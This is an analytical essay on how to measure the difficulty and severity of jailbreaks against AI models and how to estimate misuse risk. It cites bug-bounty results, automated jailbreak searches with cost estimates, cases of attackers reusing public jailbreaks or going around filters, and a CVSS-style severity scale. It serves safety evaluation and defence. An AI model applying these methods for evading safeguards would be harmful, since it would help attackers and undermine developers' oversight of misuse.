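Anthropic writes that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. Nimmo (2025), writing for OpenAI, found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google's analysts see both criminals and state-sponsored groups using AI to automate and scale up their attacks.

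Anthropic's statement is true of types of technique, but not of individual weaknesses. The French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, to take over at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking espionage team had AI agents search for unknown flaws around the clock. The agents found several in a major security product, and the team kept its working exploits in a private collection. The team tried to exploit some types of network equipment at government organisations, but it also got into systems through weak or stolen passwords.

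An attacker who has a stolen password and also knows of a flaw that the defenders don't has good reason to use the password first. If defenders notice an attack that uses the flaw, they can fix the flaw, and the attacker loses something that may have taken months to find. So when a capable group uses a simple method, an assessor can conclude that the method was enough, but learns very little about what else the group could do.

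Capable groups also do some of their work where no AI developer can see it. In mid-October 2025, the user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI might never have known this if the user hadn't come back for help with the report. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own machines. The cell in Yemen had also built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

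Hidden work isn't necessarily better, however. OpenAI searched the internet for traces of the Takaichi campaign and found ordinary memes and videos that almost nobody had seen. One video had been posted three times, and none of the copies had more than four views. The search was incomplete because platforms had removed many of the campaign's accounts.

When strong safeguards defeat a simple approach, a well-resourced group may switch to another model or invest in a better attack. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking abilities from Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards than Anthropic's older models. It gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought were weaker. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but never succeeded.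 The developer that sent 12,000 test requests eventually found a way past the safeguards.

The methods on record are probably close to the best that beginners can manage, but an assessor should treat them as a lower limit on what organised groups can do. The evidence doesn't show how far these groups' abilities exceed that limit. The limit is least informative for intelligence services, because they have the most to lose by revealing a good method.

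### What developers can see and choose to publish

Poor secrecy exposed most of the low-skilled attackers, but the cases here come mainly from the developers' own monitoring, which also detects attackers who never left a server exposed. Developers see little beyond their own models but partly make up for this by sharing leads. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian campaign in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. OpenAI began one of its investigations of Russian activity in Africa after a lead from Meta. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools.

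Developers then decide which cases to publish. Anthropic picked the most notable ones for its September report, so the count of nine influence operations and one fraud doesn't show how common each is. Fraud may produce fewer cases that seem new.

Commercial interests may encourage or discourage a developer from publishing such cases. Publishing shows customers and governments that the company is watching for misuse, and the extraction cases also support Anthropic's arguments about its Chinese competitors. But Anthropic also had to admit that Claude helped build a national surveillance system. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions the company's plans to sell shares to the public. In the same story, the computer scientist John Thickstun raises a separate objection, that companies deciding what counts as unsafe are making "value judgments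 at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

The absence of recorded cases can also have several explanations. Apart from one extraction campaign, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Their safeguards may have discouraged attackers, as Zhipu's retreat suggests. Mythos is closed to the public, so few attackers could have tried it. Anthropic may also have failed to notice misuse of these models.

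## Measuring how hard an attack is and how serious

Recorded cases mostly involve attackers who got caught, so an assessor can't rely on them to judge how hard a particular safeguard is to defeat. The assessor has to measure that difficulty, and each of the usual measures is incomplete.

| Measure | What it helps to judge | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled hours to find a weakness | How many people could discover it | How easily others can copy it |
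| Time for a novice to reuse it | How many people could use it once it spreads | Whether a novice would ever come across it |
| Queries | How much traffic the developer could notice | Work the attacker does on other models |
| Money | Who could afford the attack | Skill, stolen access and tools that somebody else built |
| Success rate | How often an attempt works | How many attempts the attacker will make |
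| Range of requests unlocked | Whether one jailbreak serves many purposes | Whether any of the answers is dangerous |
| Loss of answer quality | How much of the model's ability survives the jailbreak | Whether the attacker can spot and repair the mistakes |
| Chance of detection | How long an attacker can keep going | What the developer does about it |

Most published figures measure how often an attack succeeds or estimate how much effort it takes to discover. Testers seldom seem to measure how long a novice takes to use a copied jailbreak, although a developer worried about casual users needs that figure most. The loss of quality in a jailbroken model's answers also gets little attention. A tester can estimate it by giving the jailbroken model harmless questions about as difficult as the harmful ones and comparing its score with the model's normal score. If the score falls by half, the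 attacker is using a much weaker model than the one the developer was worried about.

### Discovery cost and reuse cost

Suppose finding an attack takes *D* minutes, using it takes *R* minutes, and *n* people use it. The average effort per person is *D*/*n* + *R*. Now suppose a developer improves its safeguards so that discovery takes seven hours instead of ten minutes. If 1,000 people use the attack and each needs five minutes, the average effort rises only from 5.01 minutes to 5.42, or about 8%.

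A single figure for "difficulty" will therefore be badly wrong for either the discoverer or everyone else. Attacks that are hard to discover still help the developer, because fewer people find them, they find them later, and the developer has a better chance of finding them first. This helps little once a working attack is public, unless the developer can block it quickly.

Reusing an attack can take almost no effort, even on a new model. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in which low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged, so anyone who already had the text needed no further effort to discover an attack on the new model. A developer can easily catch this particular failure by trying every known jailbreak on each new model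 before release.

### Counting skilled hours

The best-known early measurements come from Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bug bounty that offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many forbidden requests. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a revised version of the classifiers to public testing for a week in February 2025, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

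A long search without a success limits how easy universal jailbreaks can be to find. If testers find them at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*T*. Finding none in the bounty's 3,000 hours is therefore compatible with rates up to about one per 1,000 hours, so a success in the public trial was not very surprising. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that testers in a later bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. By the same calculation, that result rules out only rates above roughly one per 330 hours.

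The formula's main weakness is that it treats every hour as equal. The bounty's participants averaged about 16 hours each, and many hours from people of ordinary ability may be less useful than a few from someone exceptional.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids part of this problem by timing experts. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each, AISI measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak that made the model comply with most forbidden requests about biological misuse. The attacks worked about equally well, but the one on the newer system took about 40 times as much expert effort to find. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies, gives times of ten minutes and seven hours, apparently for the same comparison.

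This is real progress, but seven hours is only one working day. The progress also applies to only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies reports that attacks seeking help with biological misuse took five hours, while those seeking other harmful content took ten minutes, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

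More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Davies found that general ability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and credited gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. An assessor therefore can't assume that a developer's next model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

Expert hours also become a poorer measure of difficulty once software searches for the attack. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at AISI automatically defeated deployed safeguards using only yes-or-no feedback. Many of the attempts were flagged, which makes monitoring across requests valuable.

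### Putting a price on discovery

One way to compare automated attacks is by how much they cost. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July test of four models. FAR.AI built a toolkit that combined known kinds of jailbreak into many new ones, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models under identical conditions. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, then calculated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack.

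| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every area tested; $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

On RAND's scale of attackers, $58 is well within an amateur's budget of $1,000, while $14,000 is slightly more than a professional opportunist would spend. The comparison is rough because the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and puts in little effort, and they leave out the cost of building the toolkit. They may be too high for an expert, since expert knowledge multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. They could also be too low, because an attacker without the toolkit may never find anything.

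The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for one kind of search, and FAR.AI stresses that it isn't proof that either model is secure. It also doesn't apply to attackers who reuse an existing jailbreak, as BabidiGhost did.

### The chance of getting caught

An attack that works once in 200 attempts may be impractical if the developer closes the account after ten. The chance of detection is hard to measure, however, because nobody has a complete list of past misuse.

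*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of each conversation after it answers. The paper compares these assessments with those of a stronger classifier. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Misuse that both systems miss isn't counted, so the true detection rate could be lower. But the paper also reports that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't found.

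Even a 1% false-positive rate matters when harmful conversations are rare. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a system with these rates would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer would read about 130 flagged conversations for each real case. A priority score makes this manageable by putting the worst cases first. A flag helps stop an attacker only if someone reviews it or it triggers an automatic response.

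The chance of detection differs between discovery and reuse, which is a reason to record separate figures for detection too. Someone searching for a jailbreak may make hundreds of failed attempts that are easy to notice, while someone who copies the finished version may need only one conversation.

### A scale for severity

Developers can't determine how urgently to respond to an attack by measuring the effort it takes, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the US government placed export controls on it three days later. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

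Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and the company says the Amazon method only got past blocks on requests within that margin. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and from universal ones.

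Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, an outside tester for many AI developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but contest how serious they are and set their own timetables for fixes.

In early July, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The framework is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

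| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
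| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The sum of the four scores gives a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). However, a jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores suits this scale if each extra point also multiplies severity, just as adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers.

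Assessors may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has produced a dangerous new vulnerability in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block it.

Anthropic wants developers to use the scale to decide which findings to fix first and to discuss them with governments in consistent terms. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

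The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the gain would have been large. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today adds no capability, because every scanner already detects it.

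### Two invented weaknesses

The scores below describe two hypothetical jailbreaks. Capability gain runs from 0 to 4, and words replace the other scores where the exact number doesn't affect the comparison.

| Axis | Weakness A: hard to find, easy to reuse | Weakness B: easy but narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 1 |
| Breadth of capability gain | High | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | High | High |
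| Discoverability | 0 while it stays secret | Full score |

Weakness A is the more dangerous of the two, even though its discoverability score is zero. If somebody publishes it, that score immediately rises to the maximum, and the weakness's level may rise too, although the model hasn't changed. The developer can't control when a secret gets out, so it should calculate the ratings for before and after publication in advance and use the higher one to set its deadline for a fix.

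Weakness B is already available to everyone but adds little to what they can do. Once a public tool can do the same job, the weakness's capability gain drops to zero and it becomes CJS-0. Until then, an assessor should check whether its single target is important, because an important target could justify a higher level.

The framework largely separates reuse from discovery, since ease of weaponization assumes that the attacker already has the method. Discoverability, however, combines the effort of finding a jailbreak with whether it is still secret. Once a jailbreak leaks, it gets the same score whether it took six months or ten minutes to find. That is right for judging the current danger, but to estimate how soon someone will find the next jailbreak, the developer also has to keep a record of how many hours the original search took.

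### Objections to the framework

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats the proposal as a sign that AI developers have reached a conclusion software security teams reached years ago. The proposal's details are more disputable than its general idea.

Jailbreaks that help experts score highest on capability gain. This makes sense for the worst attacks, but a jailbreak that makes very many novices moderately competent could score low. BabidiGhost's agent, for example, apparently used only known flaws. An assessor who compared its output with existing scanners and exploit kits might see little gain, although the operator could hardly have used those tools without help.

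The baseline creates another difficulty. A jailbreak adds little marginal risk if weaker models can do the same thing, and to that extent Anthropic's argument about the Amazon finding is sound. But each developer could excuse its own failures by pointing to the others'. If several models fail in the same way, each jailbreak may get a low score even though attackers can use any of those models. The framework also has no axis for the chance of detection, and so far it covers only cyber attacks.

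It also matters who assigns the score. A developer has a commercial interest in a low rating, particularly after a high one has led a government to restrict its product. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect reports of jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and decide on a proportionate response. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS. A forum of AI developers may produce a more consistent scale than a single company, but its members also have an interest in low scores.

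A different formula can also rank the same jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a score from 0 to 10 in which 25% depends on the share of developers affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the range of subjects and 30% on the output. Ease of discovery does not affect the score. If a test covers five developers and 31 models, a jailbreak that completely defeats only one model can score at most about 6.5, even if that model is the most capable. The formula is therefore more useful to someone tracking weaknesses across the industry than to the developer of the one broken model.

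### Common errors in testing

Many tests use a fixed set of old attacks. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, measures how far a model's share of acceptable answers falls when testers apply widely known jailbreaks. A fixed set allows fair comparisons between models, and a model that does badly has an obvious problem. A good result is less informative, because developers can train their models to resist published attacks. Similarly, the new classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this doesn't show how well it would block an attack designed to get round it. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for them specifically.

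Testers also tend to give up sooner than attackers would. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. A persistent attacker would probably do better, as with prompt injection, so an assessor also needs the success rate over many attempts. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find will also look impossible to a tester who stops after two.

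Averages can hide a complete failure. If one model refuses 90% of harmful requests in each of ten subjects, and another refuses all of them in nine subjects and none in the tenth, both refuse 90% overall, but the second offers no protection in the tenth subject. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines five evaluations and counts willingness to answer harmless questions as well as refusal of harmful ones. Such an index may help a customer choose between products, but an assessor needs the separate results, especially the worst. In FAR.AI's test, Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all areas and less than half that for cyber attacks alone.

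The last common mistake is to count alarming text as harm. A jailbroken model may produce pages of confident, sinister prose that leave out the difficult steps or get them wrong. *JADES* (2025) partly addresses this by splitting a harmful question into the smaller questions that a complete answer would have to cover. It checks the response against each one and combines the results into a score, so a response that only sounds dangerous should score low.

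*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, uses another safeguard against hasty grading. Its tests covered 7,826 harmful aims, and a panel of five AI models reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them agreed. This removes many false alarms, but the panel didn't review apparent failures, so it couldn't correct successes that the first grader had missed.

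Neither method can show that the instructions would work in practice. AISI warns that its own measure of compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could understand it. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer therefore needs specialists to check the answers, as well as some evidence of what a beginner could do with them.

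## Estimating the risk across all attackers

A severity score helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect in a year. That also depends on how many people would use the jailbreak and what they could do with it. Leading developers begin with the narrower question of whose abilities a model would have to raise before it became dangerous.

### Thresholds that name the attacker

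Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to acquire and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. There may be only hundreds of these specialists.

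OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws a similar line between novices and experts, and calls its two thresholds High and Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, uses almost the same wording for its Tier 2 and Tier 3. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025) describes attackers by their resources instead of their training.

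| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | A substitute for scarce experts, for a well-funded team making new weapons |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known threats | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the full engineering or synthesis work without people |
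| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None for these weapons |

None of these lower thresholds describes a complete beginner. OpenAI's "novice" may have studied biology, so most casual users who jailbreak chatbots fall below even the lower threshold.

In April 2026, Anthropic still set its higher threshold at significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold on 26 May to more closely follow the danger it had in mind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August the company concluded that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old one, so an assessor who compares a developer's verdicts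 over time should check whether the threshold has changed as well as the model.

A minimum-knowledge attack matters most at the lower threshold, where a person with a basic science degree lacks the expertise to make the weapon or defeat the safeguards. The model may supply the weapons expertise, so the safeguards have to hold against someone who doesn't know how to defeat them. They probably will if the jailbreak takes weeks of specialist work, but if anyone can copy it, that person gets the model's full help.

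Publishing a jailbreak helps a well-funded team less than it helps attackers with less money, because the team can hire someone to find one. An easy jailbreak would still be of some help, because the team's biologists may be poor at defeating safeguards themselves and reluctant to risk letting an outsider into a secret project.

Thresholds for cyber attacks fit the recorded cases less well. OpenAI's Tier 2 covers models that substantially help small organisations, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". BabidiGhost's agent took over more than a thousand neglected servers using known weaknesses, which looks more like Tier 1 help. A developer that watches only for the higher tiers could overlook much ordinary harm from people with little skill.

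### Adding up the tiers

A threshold shows when a developer should worry, but not how much harm is likely. For that, an assessor can estimate three quantities for each tier of attacker, multiply them and add up the results:

*serious harms per year = sum over tiers of (people who try) × (share who get past the safeguards) × (chance that a success leads to serious harm)*

The assessor first has to define "serious harm". OpenAI's Governance Framework covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while its Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The example below counts much smaller harms, such as a breach that badly damages a company. All its numbers are invented, and it leaves out insiders and expert-backed teams.

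| Tier | Number who try | Chance of harm per success | Share who succeed if the attack is hard | Harms per year | Share who succeed if it is public and easy | Harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low-skilled criminals | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Organised groups | 50 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| State teams | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
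| Total | | | | 1.8 | | 7.5 |

While the attack needs long expert work, organised groups and states cause nearly all the harm, and the two lowest tiers cause about 3%. Once the attack is public and easy, total harm roughly quadruples and the two lowest tiers' share rises to 60%. The harm caused by states doesn't change, because they could already mount the attack.

Casual users account for most of the successful attacks but little of the harm. About 5,000 of them get past the safeguards, compared with 800 criminals, yet the criminals cause eight times as much harm. A safeguard that deterred every casual user and no one else would reduce total harm only from 7.5 to 7.0.

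The total for the year depends heavily on how quickly the developer fixes the easy attack. If the fix takes two weeks, the year has 50 weeks at the lower rate and two at the higher one, for a total of about 2.0. The attack would have to keep working for nearly four months to double the original total of 1.8.

That calculation assumes people try at a steady rate all year, which is optimistic. News of a jailbreak attracts users, and those who know a fix is coming have a reason to hurry. If half the year's attempts fell within the two weeks, the total would be 4.65. An assessor should estimate how many attempts will come before the fix, not just how many days the fix will take.

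Some of the harm would have happened without the AI system. If that is true of 40% of the 7.5 serious harms a year, the marginal risk is 4.5 a year. The 40% is a guess about what thousands of people would otherwise have done.

### Which inputs are least known

Each tier's contribution is the product of three inputs, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the contribution tenfold. The next table shows how such an error would change the total of 7.5.

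| Tier with the error | Total if its contribution is really a tenth as large | Total if it is really ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 7.05 | 12.0 |
| Low-skilled criminals | 3.9 | 43.5 |
| Organised groups | 5.25 | 30.0 |
| State teams | 7.05 | 12.0 |

The share of attackers who get past the safeguards is the best known of the three inputs, because developers can test it. It also can't exceed 1, so the estimate for an easy attack can't be much too high. In the invented example, an assessor who put the criminals' share at 1 instead of 0.8 would raise the estimate by only one harm a year.

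The number of people who try is much harder to estimate. Anthropic chose the most notable cases for its September threat report, so readers can't use them to count attackers. Developers can count blocked requests, but one person may send hundreds, and many come from researchers or curious customers. The number also depends on the other inputs, because an attack that becomes easy will attract people who would never have attempted a hard one. The example keeps the number fixed, but if publication tripled the number of low-skilled criminals who try, the total would be 15.5 instead of 7.5.

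The chance that a successful attack leads to serious harm is probably the least known part of the estimate, especially for the lower tiers of attackers. Most of their successes cause no serious harm, and the few that do may never be traced to a model. For biological weapons, developers rely on uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) summarises one such trial. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on a detailed marking scheme, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 raised the score to 42%. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger protections was 2.8 times, but it gave Opus 4 those protections anyway because it could no longer rule out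 the need for them.

These scores don't measure the probability of harm. Every participant's plan in the Opus 4 trial contained critical failures, so a plan that scored 63% might still have had almost no chance of working. A later model that removed the last few failures could greatly raise the chance of success while adding only a little to the score. Anthropic also gives reasons for caution: it doesn't know how skilled real attackers are, experts disagree about how much practical laboratory skill matters, and the tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

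The same uncertainty explains why a jailbreak of a weak model may hardly matter. Anthropic gives its less capable models lighter protection because it thinks they would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. In the formula, a very low chance of harm can offset a very high share of successful attacks. This argument holds only if the assessor has estimated that chance correctly.

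OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find ways to get more out of it. It also records what could invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. An estimate like the one above needs a similar record. The figure of 1.8, for instance, is valid only until someone publishes the attack.

### How often is a good jailbreak public?

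Anthropic's February report applies this kind of reasoning to biological weapons but quantifies only one part. The main concern is a person who uses a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak, one that an internet search for a term like "jailbreak" would readily find. Such jailbreaks already exist for most models that lack filters like Anthropic's classifiers.

Anthropic expects that making a biological weapon would take months, and that someone without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or longer. A jailbreak that works briefly, covers only a few questions or makes the model less accurate would therefore be of limited use. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that good public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It also expected to notice if they became more common, and would then consider costly countermeasures.

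As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it launched the classifiers in May 2025. Bug bounty participants and outside testers had found private ones, most of which seemed to weaken the model's answers. Anthropic had fixed all except the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped.

Nine months without a known case is encouraging, but by the calculation used earlier for unsuccessful searches, it is compatible with a true rate of up to about one public jailbreak every three months. If each took two weeks to fix, one would be available about 15% of the time. That is within Anthropic's predicted range, so the record is consistent with the prediction but doesn't establish it or show that the real figure is much lower.

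The prediction is also less reassuring about patient attackers. One day in five to ten is 9 to 18 days of a three-month project, enough time to ask dozens of questions. If those days were consecutive, the attacker could collect a detailed plan and work from it afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that short interactions might give significant uplift and says it is less confident in its safeguards if they do. It has no confident view on whether they do, but expects attackers who have months to work to benefit far more from sustained help than from a single conversation. That expectation is plausible, but jailbreak testing can't confirm it.

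In the invented example, availability on 10% to 20% of days would raise the yearly total from 1.8 to between 2.4 and 2.9. That might be acceptable for fraud, but it would be alarming for a weapon that could start a pandemic.

Anthropic thinks several other routes are each less likely. An attacker might find a private jailbreak, but Anthropic argues that even extensive testing finds only a limited number, and that a fix for one may block others that exploit the same weakness. An attacker might also misuse the account of a trusted customer who is exempt from the classifiers, or steal the model.

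An attacker could also buy a private jailbreak. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and it argues that any buyer could report the one they bought and collect the reward. A seller would therefore have to charge more than the reward or sell only to people who would keep quiet. Anthropic also points out that the purchase itself might expose the buyer.

Recorded cases suggest that jailbreaks can circulate privately more easily than this implies. BabidiGhost got his jailbreak from a more skilled group's toolkit, and Trim posted a tutorial on a criminal forum. These cases show that an attack can reach unskilled people without becoming public in Anthropic's sense. But both jailbreaks were for hacking, and BabidiGhost's agent ran on a DeepSeek model, so they don't show that anyone has traded a way past Anthropic's biological filters.

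How Anthropic looked for such trade had also changed. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 safeguards report that it ran more powerful classifiers after conversations to identify jailbreaks. By February it had made this a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. It still had its bounty and contractors who searched forums and black markets, but these methods miss people who neither report nor advertise their jailbreaks. The self-assessment system that Zhang and colleagues describe may since have filled part of the gap.

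According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a detailed commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the August successor to the February report largely repeated its discussion of classifiers. Mowshowitz noticed that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. This weakens the February argument about private jailbreaks. If one outside team can find many that a large bounty programme missed, the limited number found so far depends more on who was searching than on how many exist.

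Anthropic had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In the August report, it raised its rating of the February risk to low, The Next Web reports, because it had overlooked contractor platforms on which the filters weren't running. Someone using those platforms wouldn't have needed a jailbreak. An estimate of the share of attackers who get past the safeguards should therefore include people who go around them, whom jailbreak tests don't count.

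*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) takes a more quantitative approach. It sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an imaginary developer. The developer first has testers attack the safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. It then enters that estimate into a model of uplift, which calculates how far the extra effort would discourage or defeat people who want to misuse the system. The developer keeps updating the result after release so that it can respond if the risk rises.

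This makes explicit the step from effort to harm, which Anthropic leaves to judgement. If a jailbreak takes an attacker an extra week, some will give up and others will have less time for the rest of the project. Readers can dispute each assumption and see how the answer changes. Anthropic bases its reasoning on a real product and months of experience with it, but concludes with the words "very low", which it doesn't define as a probability.

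Both approaches have the same weakness as the formula, because they also need an estimate of how many people would try and how often they would succeed. A developer using the example safety case should run the uplift model twice, once with the effort needed to discover a jailbreak and once with the much smaller effort needed to reuse it.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Developers disagree with their critics, and sometimes with their own earlier policies, about whether to count harm that attackers could have done with another system. The argument for leaving it out is that blocking a request protects nobody, and may inconvenience honest users, if it only sends the attacker to a rival model. Anthropic used a version of this argument to defend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, in a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison quotes.

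Open-weight models strengthen the argument, because their safeguards are often weak and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The best open-weight models may be only three to six months behind the best closed ones.

A gap that short limits how long a jailbreak of a particular closed model adds to the risk. Suppose the easy attack in the invented example works only on a newly released model and nobody ever fixes it. The marginal risk is 4.5 harms a year until an equally capable open-weight model appears, and zero afterwards if every attacker can switch to it. The jailbreak then adds about 1.1 harms in all if the gap is three months, and about twice as many if it is six.

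But a leading developer keeps releasing better models, and each release reopens the gap. Until it closes again, a jailbreak gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that attackers can switch models without expense or effort. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware or a company willing to host them, and a casual user may give up instead of switching. The gap may also vary by type of harm.

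Marginal risk, like severity scores, can hide a shared failure. Suppose two equally capable models each have an easy jailbreak, and attackers cause 7.5 harms a year if at least one jailbreak works and 3 if neither does. Fixing only one model prevents nothing, so each developer can truthfully put its marginal risk at zero, even though fixing both would prevent 4.5 harms a year.

Anthropic tries to deal with this in its reports by giving two ratings. Marginal risk is the risk that the company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had similar models and practices. In the two-model example, marginal risk would be zero and absolute risk would include the 4.5.

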